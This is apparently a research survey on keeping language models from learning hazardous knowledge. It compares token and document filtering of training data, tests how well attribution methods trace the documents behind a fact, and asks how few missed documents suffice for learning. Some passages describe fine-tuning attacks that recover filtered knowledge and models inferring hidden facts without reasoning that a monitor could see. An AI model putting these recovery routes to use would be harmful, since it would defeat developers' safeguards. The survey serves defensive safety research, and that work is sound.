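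The 7,000-fold figure calls for some caution. A model of 22 million parameters is smaller than any in the series, so the figure appears to depend on extending a trend line past the models that Rathi and Radford trained. Loss also falls slowly as computation grows, so a modest difference in loss corresponds to an enormous ratio of computation. If loss fell as the 0.05 power of computation, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a medical loss 1.56 times as high, and a 30-fold slowdown 1.19 times. Token filtering still does much better, but its advantage in loss is much smaller than the more than 200-fold gap between the two slowdowns.

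The slowdown also depends on how distinct the subject is. Roland and colleagues used a similar measure on small models trained on synthetic children's stories. When they left out all stories about deadlines, the filtered model did as well on such stories as an unfiltered model 65% of the way through its training, a slowdown by a factor of only about 1.5. Stories about deadlines use much the same words as other stories, so the model could learn most of what it needed from the rest.

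### Exam questions and free answers

Rathi and Radford also tested whether the losses affected the models' answers. After training on question-answering, the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, MedMCQA and MedQA-USMLE. The token-filtered models scored lower than the document-filtered one on MedQA-USMLE and the medical parts of MMLU. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no effect on scores in science outside biology or in the humanities.

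In free-form answers to everyday health questions, token filtering reduced the share of factually correct responses by a factor of up to 20, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, and the shares of relevant and coherent responses by a factor of about three. Document filtering did less harm. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the document-filtered model gave an answer that correctly named contaminated food but included some errors. The model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the model trained with placeholders described botulism as a kind of cell. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models compared temperatures in a way that seemed to be about the weather.

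The model gives these answers without recognising that it lacks the knowledge, and a developer would want it to decline instead. This could be hard to teach, since a model might need to know a subject to recognise it. Rathi and Radford trained each model to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests. The model trained with placeholders refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and didn't noticeably start refusing other requests. The model trained with masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

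Their explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This fits a further test, in which small token-filtered models could separate medical text from other text but were poor at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse questions on the whole filtered subject, but would struggle to make it refuse questions on one part and attempt those on another.

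### A second team's comparison

Rathi and Radford attacked their filtered models by fine-tuning them on medical papers until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. Compared with the unlearning method from Li and colleagues, the attack on the largest models needed 13 times as many tokens after token removal, three times as many after loss masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Token removal therefore took nearly nine times as many tokens to undo as document filtering.

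Glarou and Jaggi later rebuilt token removal as a baseline for their own method and found a much smaller advantage. They used the same subject and kind of corpus, but a different training algorithm and somewhat smaller models. The losses in the table below are increases over an unfiltered model's loss on the correct answers to exam questions. The last column shows how many times longer token removal withstood fine-tuning than document filtering did.

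| Parameters | Medical loss, documents removed | Medical loss, tokens removed | Biology loss, documents removed | Biology loss, tokens removed | Resistance of token removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 1.39 | 2.39 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 1.26× |
| 224 million | 1.24 | 2.47 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 1.51× |
| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 1.50× |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 3.04 | 0.44 | 1.01 | 2.16× |

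At the largest size, both filters removed the same share of the corpus's tokens, 20%. Token removal did more than twice as much damage to medicine, presumably because far more of the text it removed was medical, but it also did more than twice as much damage to biology. Across all four sizes, biology loss rose by between a quarter and a third as much as medical loss with either filter, so in Glarou and Jaggi's results token removal is stronger but not clearly more selective.

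This doesn't refute Rathi and Radford, who compared the two filters at equal medical loss across a range of settings. Glarou and Jaggi tried only one setting of the document filter, and a stricter one might have damaged biology much more by the time it harmed medicine as much as the token filter did. Their token filter was also aggressive, hiding 15% or 20% of tokens when the threshold with the best F1 score would have hidden 9.2%, so some of what it hid was probably biology. Still, the claim that token filtering spares the neighbouring subject comes from one team, and the only other comparison gives it little support.

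Glarou and Jaggi's attack results also depend heavily on how recovery is measured. They stopped the attack on each 521-million-parameter model as soon as it predicted medical papers as well as an unfiltered one, then gave it the exam questions. The token-filtered model's loss on the medical questions had fallen only from 2.64 to 2.34, and the document-filtered model's had risen from 1.37 to 1.54. Both had learned to predict medical papers without learning to answer medical questions, so the last column of the table is a poor guide to how soon an attacker would recover usable knowledge.

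### Poor labels and strict thresholds

Medicine is an easy subject to label. To see what happens when labels are worse, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's decisions at random. Their best classifier already disagreed with the autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. If its accuracy is $a$ and the share of flipped decisions is $r$, the new error rate is

$$1 - a(1-r) - r(1-a)$$

With $a = 0.89$, flipping one decision in ten raises the error rate to about 19%. Even small increases in the error rate made the filter much less effective. Its effectiveness fell fastest with the first added errors and levelled off once the labels were already bad.

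Random flips are a harsh test, though, because they let unwanted tokens through everywhere, including the ones any classifier would have caught. A developer with a mediocre classifier can lower its threshold so that it removes nearly everything medical, along with a lot of other text. Rathi and Radford found that this works if the model is large enough, because a large model can learn the other subjects from what remains, although it performs somewhat worse on everything. Glarou and Jaggi had made the same tradeoff with their document filter. At the threshold with the best F1 score, the filter would have left 15% of medical documents in the corpus. They chose a threshold that removed 99% of them instead, and more than half of the documents it removed weren't medical.

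Token classifiers can also be trained on coarser labels. Rathi and Radford had a language model label whole sentences or documents, then gave each token the label of the passage containing it. Classifiers trained on these labels made only slightly worse filters than those trained on token-level labels, although the gap grew with model size. In another test, they used a very small classifier to label the training data for a larger one. The larger classifier outperformed the small one when classifying tokens, but not when classifying documents. These results matter for subjects like weapons biology, for which a public autoencoder may have no suitable features.

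When Rathi and Radford set each classifier's threshold to remove exactly 20% of tokens, more accurate classifiers generally made better filters. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did not find this pattern, which might be because their filters removed different amounts of text.

Filtering also has to begin early. It was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford started it 40% of the way through training. Missing labels affect filtering differently from random errors. When Roland and colleagues trained models with only part of the unwanted data labelled, filtering removed abilities far less well than their own modular method.

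### Related tokens and influential tokens

Rathi and Radford call filtering "a blunt instrument". Their classifier identifies tokens that are about medicine, but the ideal filter would remove tokens that make a model better at something dangerous. Most medical tokens teach nothing dangerous, and some tokens that improve a dangerous ability may not look medical. They suggest selecting data by its influence, as estimated by an attribution method, but they didn't try it.

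They take their results as evidence that relatedness is a good enough substitute for influence. It clearly is for medicine, but their experiment could hardly have shown otherwise, because they wanted to remove ability in the whole subject. A developer worried about weapons wants to remove only a small part of virology, and most tokens about virology are irrelevant to that goal. A token filter aimed at virology would leave more of the page than a document filter would, but it would still delete the explanation of the measles vaccine.

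A developer with good labels could aim the classifier at something narrower, such as a single laboratory technique, without using attribution. Someone would still have to describe the target and label examples of it. Because the target is so rare, most of the flagged tokens would again be false alarms, but each false alarm would remove only a phrase instead of a page.

Attribution could more clearly help with text that teaches the fact without looking relevant. Suppose a local sports report says that the Carleton team drove home to Northfield, Minnesota. A classifier for text about colleges might classify the sentence as only about sport and leave it in. An influence score could in principle identify it, if the score were reliable for such a short passage. Rathi and Radford's experiment doesn't show how much a model learns from such sentences, because they measured the combined effect of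 everything their filter missed.

Lee, Han and Yun (2026) doubt that removal is the right aim. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, they argue that hazardous and harmless knowledge in the same field share too much vocabulary and causal structure to be separated. They put a special marker on hazardous sentences during further pretraining, then train the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker is present and to refuse when it is absent. In models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy on hazardous questions without the marker stayed near 18%, and the models kept 93% of the ordinary version's MMLU performance. The method suits a company that controls access to its model, but it gives much less protection once the parameters are public, because the model still contains the knowledge and has been trained to reveal it when the marker is present.

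None of these filtering experiments used hazardous facts, and the largest token-filtered model had 1.8 billion parameters, making it far smaller than the models developers now release. The trend up to that size favours filtering, but Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. If so, missed tokens and any method that could find them would matter more as models grow.

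## How well tracing methods find the documents behind a fact

To remove a fact by tracing, a developer has to find the documents that teach it among hundreds of millions of others. Akyürek and colleagues created the first test of this kind in 2022. They fine-tuned a language model on sentences stating facts it hadn't known, so they could be fairly sure which sentences had taught it each fact, and then checked whether attribution methods could identify those sentences. Scoring every training sentence took too much computation, so for each fact the methods scored only a small pool that was certain to contain the right sentences along with some distractors. Even then, the methods did worse on real facts than BM25, a word-matching search formula.

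A developer has no such pool and must search the whole corpus. Chang and colleagues found this much harder when they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, of which an average of 2.5 stated each fact. They scored each method by its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence, averaged over all the facts. TRAK, a gradient-based method that had done well in earlier tests, scored 0.401 when each fact had 300 distractors but only 0.001 over the full set, the score a method would get if its first correct sentence always came 1,000th.

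A larger pool is harder partly because more distractors outscore the correct sentence by chance. If one in a thousand does, there will usually be none among 300 distractors but about 19,600 among 19.6 million. TRAK also had flaws that didn't show up in the small pool. It adjusted each document's score by the model's average confidence over the whole document rather than token by token, and it didn't correct for the size of the gradients. Chang and colleagues built a method without these flaws, TrackStar, which scored 0.365 on the same 19.6 million sentences.

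### How TrackStar scores a document

TrackStar simplifies the influence formula enough to apply it to a whole corpus. It turns every document and every query into a list of 65,536 numbers and compares the lists:

1. It runs the document through the trained model and calculates the gradient of the loss. For a query, which is a prompt with its answer, it counts only the loss on the answer.
2. It divides each parameter's gradient by the typical size of that parameter's gradients. Otherwise, a few parameters with large gradients on almost any text would dominate the score. The optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training, has already estimated these sizes.
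3. It multiplies the result by random matrices, which shrinks billions of numbers to 65,536. Gradients that pointed in similar directions before this random projection still roughly do so afterwards. TrackStar can store the short list and reuse it for every later query.
4. It reduces the weight of directions that many gradients share, as an approximation to the inverse Hessian. Chang and colleagues included the gradients of their queries in this step, because the top results otherwise tended to be texts that mimicked the form of the question.
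5. It scales each list to a length of 1, so that a document can't score highly just by having a large gradient.
6. It takes the dot product of the document's list and the query's list. A higher score means that the document supports the answer more strongly.

In symbols, the score of a document $z$ for a query $z_q$ is

$$\text{score}(z, z_q) = \frac{G(z)\cdot G(z_q)}{\lVert G(z)\rVert\,\lVert G(z_q)\rVert}, \qquad G(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

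where $V$ holds the typical squared gradient of each parameter, $P$ is the random projection and $R$ is the approximation to the Hessian. The exponent is −1/2 instead of −1 because the correction applies once to the document and once to the query.

The fifth step, scaling, mattered most. Suppose each list has only two numbers, and the query is (1, 0), a short page about Carleton is (2, 0), and a long, irrelevant page is (6, 8). The dot products are 2 and 6, so the irrelevant page ranks first. After scaling, the scores are 1 and 0.6, and the page about Carleton ranks first. When Chang and colleagues left out steps 4 and 5 in their largest test, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.003. Restoring the scaling raised it to 0.252, and restoring the Hessian step as well raised it to 0.338.

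### Stating a fact and influencing an answer

For that test, Chang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on C4, a public collection of English web text, and searched all 365 million of C4's passages for the sources of about 5,400 harmless facts. They compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, an embedding model. Like TrackStar, an embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, but it is trained to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and it uses no information from the model under study.

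Chang and colleagues used two measures besides the mean reciprocal rank. Recall@10 is the share of facts for which at least one of the top ten passages states the fact. The tail-patch test measures influence by training the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and recording how much the probability of the correct answer rises. They averaged this gain over the top ten passages for each fact.

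| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Recall@10 | Tail-patch gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 0.826 | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | 2.11 |

BM25 and Gecko were much better at finding passages that state a fact, but TrackStar's passages did more than twice as much to make the model give the right answer. Weak statements of the facts in the search methods' results don't explain this gap, because among the Wikipedia sentences, even those labelled as stating a fact raised the probability of the answer by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for those TrackStar chose.

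Many of the passages TrackStar ranked highest help the model guess the fact. For the fact that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage was about Gerlaw City, which is named after Robert Gerlaw. For the fact that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, it was a note about a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. For the fact that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, it was a biography of a professor whose first name is also Alemayehu. A few passages were unrelated to the fact, such as a podcast about comics for Cadillac's founding in Detroit.

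Even when the names in a fact appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, only about 40% of the top ten passages TrackStar returned stated the fact. Another 40% contained at least part of a name from the fact. The share that stated the fact was lower for the most common facts, perhaps because gradients shrink once a model knows a fact well.

A developer who deleted the top ten passages for such a fact would therefore remove about four that state it and six that don't. For the fact of whom Disneyland is named after, the deleted passages would include a page of local history from Illinois. For a fact from virology, some of the six would probably be ordinary virology, which tracing is supposed to spare.

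Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured some of this benign loss in a model with 300 million parameters. They deleted 11,522 fine-tuning examples to try to remove 50 facts, then fine-tuned the model again from the start. Accuracy on other facts of the same kinds fell by 8 to 15 percentage points when improved gradient-based methods chose the examples, compared with 2.4 points when BM25 chose them. But the gradient-based deletions also did more damage to the 50 targeted facts.

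The gap between influence and entailment may narrow as models improve. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar ranked passages stating the fact more highly in larger models and later in training, which suggests that better models rely more on text that contains the answer. But their largest model had 8 billion parameters, and the one result from a much larger model is discouraging. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC, a gradient-based method that approximates the Hessian more carefully, to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents supporting a fact reached the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

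The tail-patch test is also an imperfect guide to the effect of removing a passage, because it adds the passage to an already trained model and so is affected by saturation too. TrackStar's gains on the Wikipedia sentences were 1.42 points for facts the model got wrong and 0.69 points for facts it got right.

### What recall@10 leaves out

BM25's recall@10 of 0.845 means that, for 84.5% of the facts, its top 10 results included at least one passage stating the fact. It is not the share of all such passages that BM25 found.

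Suppose a developer wants to remove the locations of three colleges from a corpus, and 40 passages state each location. Among the top ten results for each college, one passage states Carleton's location, all ten state the second college's, and none state the third's. Recall@10 is 67%, because the top ten include at least one correct passage for two of the three colleges. But the method found only 11 of the 120 passages, or 9%, so removing those would leave 109 in the corpus.

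The developer could delete more than ten passages per fact, but Chang and colleagues didn't measure how many correct passages appear further down the list or how much irrelevant text is mixed in with them. Their results therefore don't show what share of the restatements a tracer would remove, or whether the remaining ones could still teach the model the fact.

Yu and colleagues measured the share of restatements each method found when they tried to remove their 50 facts. The training set had 1.56 million examples, with labels for those that stated each fact, and each method could delete as many examples as there were restatements in total. BM25 deleted 76% of the average fact's restatements, and the best gradient-based method deleted 28%. The examples were short Wikipedia sentences with one word or phrase blanked out, and restatements on the open web are likely to be more varied.

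### The same fact in other words

BM25 was ahead again in *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark that repeated this kind of test with newer models. With Pythia-1B, BM25 had a recall@50 of 0.780, while the best gradient-based method scored 0.226. However, all of these tests suit BM25 because each fact links two names, and a page that says where Carleton College is will almost always contain the word "Carleton". The labels on the Wikipedia sentences also came partly from matching names, which Chang and colleagues acknowledge slightly favours methods that match words.

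Practical knowledge often involves no names. "Dough rises faster in a warm kitchen" and "leave the loaf to prove by the oven" teach much the same thing without sharing a word. BM25 matches words, so if hazardous knowledge is more like baking advice than like the address of a college, BM25's results on these tests overstate how well it would find the documents behind that knowledge.

The evidence is mixed on whether rewording a query hurts BM25. When Chang and colleagues changed their prompts to forms such as "The birthplace of X is", BM25's mean reciprocal rank on the Wikipedia sentences hardly changed, from 0.592 to 0.603. But when Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) ran their queries through an automatic paraphraser in *FASTTRACK*, BM25's precision and recall both fell sharply. Chang and colleagues' test kept every name intact, which may explain the difference. Akyürek and colleagues had earlier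 invented entities that went by several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and found that gradient-based methods did much better relative to BM25 on facts about them.

Gecko should handle rewording better than BM25 because it compares meanings. It did only about as well in the tests by Chang and colleagues, but BM25 could always match names in those tests, so there was little room for Gecko to do better.

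A passage can be similar to a fact in wording or meaning without supporting it. Chen, Kang and colleagues searched for sources of the claim that a company's websites reached more than 100 million visitors a month. The second result from BM25 matched nearly all the words but gave the figure as over 95 million, so it didn't support the claim. Their own method, FASTTRACK, first sorts the corpus into clusters of similar texts, and a language model gives each cluster keywords. For each query, FASTTRACK picks the clusters with matching keywords, and the language model marks each text in them as supporting the fact or not.

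FASTTRACK had an F1 score of 0.72, compared with 0.40 for BM25, on 100 queries over 10,000 of the sentences that Akyürek and colleagues had collected. Its precision was 0.81 and its recall 0.69. On a second dataset, built from Wikipedia revisions that often contradict each other, FASTTRACK had an F1 score of 0.91 and BM25 had 0.55. FASTTRACK still scored 0.88 on that dataset when the corpus was increased to 100,000 texts.

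Checking for support is worth doing, but the language model can only check what the first stage finds. On the sentences from Akyürek and colleagues, even a model that judged every passage correctly would have had a recall of only 0.83, because the keywords missed some of the right clusters. The language model also made mistakes, such as failing to recognize that the President of the Executive Yuan is the premier of Taiwan. C4 has 3,650 times as many passages as the larger of the two corpora, so even a low false positive rate would produce many false positives.

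BM25, Gecko and FASTTRACK don't need the model whose knowledge the developer wants to limit, so the developer could use them to clean a corpus before training. Each is in effect a filter for a very narrow topic. Gradient-based methods need a model that has already trained on the data, but so far the information they get from it hasn't made them better at finding the passages that state a fact.

Gradient-based methods also have trouble with rewording. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) found that a document's influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order from the query. A page that says "the United States has many small colleges, including Carleton" might therefore score close to zero for a query that starts with Carleton and ends with "USA".

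This may be an accurate estimate of influence. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) reports that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", so the page may teach the model little about which country Carleton is in. But it could still teach it to name Carleton when someone asks for a small American college. A developer who wanted to remove the connection altogether would have to trace it in both directions.

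*Concept Influence* (2026) attributes part of the problem to starting from a single query, which favours documents with similar wording or sentence structure. It proposes starting instead from a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a concept. This should make attribution less sensitive to wording, but it widens the target from a fact to something more like a topic.

### Better gradient scores since 2024

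Yu and colleagues studied why gradient-based methods miss so many restatements. They fine-tuned a model on invented facts, such as a made-up function always returning a certain value, and varied how many differently worded documents stated each one. For a fact stated in $N$ documents, each method got $N$ guesses, and its score was the share of the $N$ documents it found.

EK-FAC found 70% of the relevant documents when each fact appeared in one document, but only 45% when each appeared in 50. TRAK fell from 88% to 7%, and TrackStar never found more than 22%. The drop with repetition is a problem for removal, because models learn best the facts that a corpus repeats most often. The team then added misleading documents that copied the format of the queries but described other functions. After that, no gradient-based method averaged more than 15%, while BM25 found 96%, helped by the functions'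 distinctive names.

The problem lay largely in how the methods turn a document into a single score. They average over all its tokens, although only a few of them convey the fact. The usual loss makes matters worse by giving those few tokens very small gradients once the model has learned the fact. If the model gives a token the probability $p$, then

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\;\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

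The left side is the gradient of the usual loss. The gradient on the right is that of a different loss, based on the token's odds, and doesn't have the factor $1-p$. Suppose a page says that Carleton College is in the USA, and the trained model already expects "USA" with a probability of 0.99. The factor is then 0.01, so the most informative word on the page counts for a hundredth as much as it would under the other loss.

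Yu and colleagues switched to the odds-based loss and averaged only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens. Across six methods, these changes increased the share of documents found by an average of 35 to 72 percentage points. With the misleading documents present, the share rose from 6% to 100% for EK-FAC, but only from 3% to 13% for TrackStar. Chang and colleagues had also tried an odds-based loss and found little difference, but they multiplied the missing factor back in, which largely cancels the change.

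The same two changes helped much less on real facts. In the attempt to remove 50 facts from the 300-million-parameter model, they raised the share of restatements that EK-FAC found from 17% to 28%. Invented functions are easier to trace because their names appear nowhere else and the model can't predict what they return. On another set of invented facts, which were rules for sorting objects into queues, the improved EK-FAC found 55% of the documents and BM25 found all of them.

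Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the documents ranked as influential for a fact contain it. They trained small models with and without the sentences that stated a fact, to confirm that those sentences had taught it, and then examined the sentences that three gradient-based methods, including TrackStar, ranked highest. These were relevant on average but didn't always contain the fact, and the results varied with the method, model size and kind of knowledge.

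They also tried subtracting a document's influence on a wrong answer from its influence on the right one. For Carleton, this would be the influence on "USA" minus the influence on "Canada". A page that only teaches the model to answer this kind of prompt with a country supports both answers about equally, so its score is around zero. In principle, the subtraction could spare pages like the one about Gerlaw City, but not a page that makes the model more likely to say "USA" about any college.

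Other recent papers report progress on the tail-patch test. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports higher scores than TrackStar, but on only 25 queries and against a version of TrackStar without its adjustment for the queries. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports up to 2.2 times the score of an earlier method on a model with 70 billion parameters, searching at most 3.8 million examples. Scores from different papers aren't always comparable. For example, *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) trains on the top 128 documents together and measures the change in the logarithm of the probability.

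As the C4 test showed, a method with better tail-patch scores doesn't necessarily find more of the documents a developer would want to delete. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a system that retrieves the training passages most similar in meaning to the model's output. It doesn't estimate influence, because the Hessian would be intractable at its scale, and its developers call the result a proxy for influence, not a causal account.

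## What a model learns from the documents that removal misses

Topic filters and tracers both miss some of their target documents. How much this matters depends on how many statements of a fact a model needs to recall it, and on whether the model can infer the fact from text that never states it.

### How often a model has to see a fact

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took a large set of trivia questions and counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of the questions with about 10 such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000.

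The evidence suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. On a second set of questions, people given the background text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model without the relevant documents, and its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many. They judged that collecting five times as much data would usually bring only a small gain in accuracy. By the same reasoning, deleting four out of every five documents that state a fact should reduce accuracy only slightly.

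Larger models learn more from the same number of documents. On the most common facts, BLOOM-176B was over four times as accurate as the smallest BLOOM model. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) extended this to newer models by asking 38 of them for scholarly references and checking over 8,900 of the results. Recall followed an S-shaped curve that depended on the model's size and on how much its training data covered the topic. These two variables explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and between 74% and 94% within a family. On such a curve, a larger model needs less text to reach the same recall, so a corpus that is clean enough for a small model may still contain too much hazardous text for a large one.

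Researchers can count a model's exposures to a fact exactly if they invent the fact and insert every statement of it into the training data. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters improved quickly over the first 300 exposures to a fact and levelled off at around 1,000. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that models rarely learned facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and that recall climbed between about 10 and 100 exposures. Models needed more exposures when the facts were inserted into natural text, or when training used four-bit numbers, which are less precise but take less computation.

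### When a tracer finds 900 documents out of 1,000

Suppose 1,000 documents state where Carleton College is, and a tracer finds 900 of them. Kandpal and colleagues give BLOOM-176B's accuracy in figures only for 10 and 10,000 documents. If accuracy rises evenly with the logarithm of the count between those points, each tenfold increase adds 10 percentage points:

$$A(n) \approx 25 + 10\,\log_{10}\frac{n}{10}$$

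Here $n$ is the number of documents and $A$ is the percentage of questions about equally common facts that the model answers correctly. The model has about a 45% chance of correctly answering where Carleton is when all 1,000 documents are in the corpus, and about a 35% chance when only 100 remain. Deleting 90% of the documents therefore reduces the model's chance of answering correctly by less than a quarter.

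| Share of documents found | Documents left | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 45% |
| 28% | 720 | 44% |
| 76% | 240 | 39% |
| 90% | 100 | 35% |
| 99% | 10 | 25% |

Finding 90% of the restatements is optimistic. When Yu and colleagues tried to remove 50 facts, their best gradient-based method found 28% of the restatements and BM25 found 76%. At those rates, the chance that the model learns the answer would fall by only one percentage point with the gradient-based method and six with BM25.

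These estimates are rough. Kandpal and colleagues checked by hand 300 of the documents they had counted as relevant, and only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. So 1,000 documents that state the fact would appear as about 3,000 in their counts. Correcting for this raises every estimate in the table by about five points, but the model still loses only ten points when the tracer finds 90% of the documents.

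The curves for invented facts are steeper, but they give different estimates of how much a model would learn from 100 documents. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, the curve is flat at 1,000 exposures and steep at 100, so deleting documents to get from 1,000 to 100 should reduce recall considerably. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, most of the rise in recall has happened by 100 exposures, so the developer would have to get the number of documents much closer to ten for a similar effect. Both experiments used facts that the models could not guess, whereas a model that has forgotten Carleton may still guess that a college with an English name is in the United States.

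Tracing looks more promising for rare facts. If only 50 documents state a fact, a tracer that finds 90% of them leaves five, and models rarely learned invented facts from so few exposures. Many hazardous facts may well be this rare. But models often fail to learn such facts even from the whole corpus, which leaves less for tracing to prevent. And when a larger model can learn a fact from a handful of documents, an imperfect tracer would struggle to remove it.

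The same arithmetic applies to a topic filter, which may leave a hundred passing mentions of Carleton's location in travel blogs and sports reports.

### Why varied wording matters

What a model learns from the remaining documents depends on their wording as well as their number. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with six-sentence biographies of 100,000 invented people, which gave facts such as birth date, university and employer. They trained models on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and then tested them on questions about the other half.

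With one biography per person, a model could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions. Even a larger model that had seen each biography 1,350 times answered almost none. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. When the five biographies differed only in sentence order, accuracy was about 70%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict facts from the model's internal activity at different points in a biography. When the model had seen only one version of each biography, accuracy for the employer stayed at about 2% until the model reached the word just before the employer. The model had tied the employer to the preceding sentences rather than to the person's name. When the model had seen varied versions, a classifier could predict nearly every fact as soon as the model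 had read the name.

This makes the 100 documents in the Carleton example more worrying. A tracer that matches words will find the plainest statements of the fact and miss the oddly worded ones, so the documents left in the training data will be unusually varied. A model is likely to learn more from a hundred different sentences about Carleton than from a hundred copies of one. A developer could reasonably prefer a tracer that misses 100 near-identical pages to one that misses 50 very different ones.

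Leaving a single wording in the corpus would also be unsafe, because the model may be able to use the fact as well as recite it. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the main training, accuracy reached 86.6% with one biography per person, and web text is full of questions and answers. Varied biographies of some people also made a model better at answering questions about others who had only one. A real corpus describes many colleges in many ways, which may help a model use the one remaining sentence about Carleton. Even if the model could only recite that sentence, someone who knows how it begins could ask the model to finish it.

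### Longer gaps between exposures

Deleting documents also lengthens the gaps between a fact's appearances in training, which gives the model more time to forget it. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* describes an experiment that inserted passages into OLMo's training data, some once, some ten times verbatim, and some ten times in different wordings, with 100 training steps between appearances. Verbatim copies produced the larger immediate gain, but the model generally forgot them faster. By 2,000 steps, the improvement was about the same for both kinds of repetition.

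The share of the gain that the model kept fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of steps since the last exposure grew tenfold. Extrapolating this trend gives the interval after which the model has lost the whole gain, which the researchers call the learnability threshold. If exposures are always further apart than this, the model loses each gain before the next exposure and never learns the fact, however long training lasts.

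Suppose training lasts 500,000 steps and 1,000 documents about Carleton are spread evenly through it, so the fact appears every 500 steps. If the developer removes 900 of the documents, the gap becomes 5,000 steps. With a threshold of 2,000 steps, the model would learn the fact from the full data but not from the filtered data, a far better result for the developer than the ten-point drop estimated from BLOOM.

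The threshold is a projection, though, and the researchers expect it to differ between facts. It also depends on the batch size, the number of texts that a model processes at each step. When they cut the batch to a sixteenth of its original size, the projected point of complete forgetting came dozens of times sooner. Developers of large models train with large batches, which should help those models retain rare facts. *LMEnt* also reports that models learned about 8% of the facts that the corpus mentioned only one to ten times. The share of facts learned was highest in the last 20,000 steps of training, presumably because the model had little time to forget them. If so, a document that removal misses does more harm if it appears near the end of training than at the start.

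### Facts that no document states

Even if a tracer found every statement of a fact, removing them all might not keep a model from learning it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can infer a fact from many training examples that each only hint at it. In their best-known task, they chose five cities, including Paris and Lagos, and replaced each name with a number, such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between these cities and others at least 2,000 kilometres away. No example named a hidden city, and any single distance fits many places.

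The models named the right city 56% of the time. They could also say what people eat there, giving the correct food a probability of 57% when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The table shows GPT-3.5's results on all five tasks.

| Task | What each training example gave | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distance or direction from a hidden city to a known one | The city | Named it 56% of the time |
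| Coins | Flips of a biased coin | How often it lands heads | The answers of 22 out of 24 models revealed whether their coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time |
| Functions | An input to a hidden arithmetic rule and its output | The rule | Could define most simple rules, but struggled with more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed rules | Both rules | Poor, but better than guessing |
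| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the right values an average probability of 80% |

The models seem to have made these inferences during training. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples into the prompt of an ordinary GPT-3.5 and asked the same questions, it did worse than those models on every task and essentially failed on the cities, the coins and the parity problem. They didn't let it reason step by step before answering, so a developer who monitors what a model writes would have had no chance to notice it inferring the fact.

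Treutlein and colleagues studied this problem because developers might censor dangerous facts, but they doubt that the models they tested could infer dangerous knowledge in a similar way, since that would require much more complex inferences. The models also saw 5,045 examples about each hidden city, all with the same label and with little else mixed in, whereas the hints in a pretraining corpus would be fewer and scattered among millions of irrelevant documents. On the other hand, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models attempted, and current models are far more capable than either. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is suggestive at best, since OpenAI hasn't disclosed how they differ.

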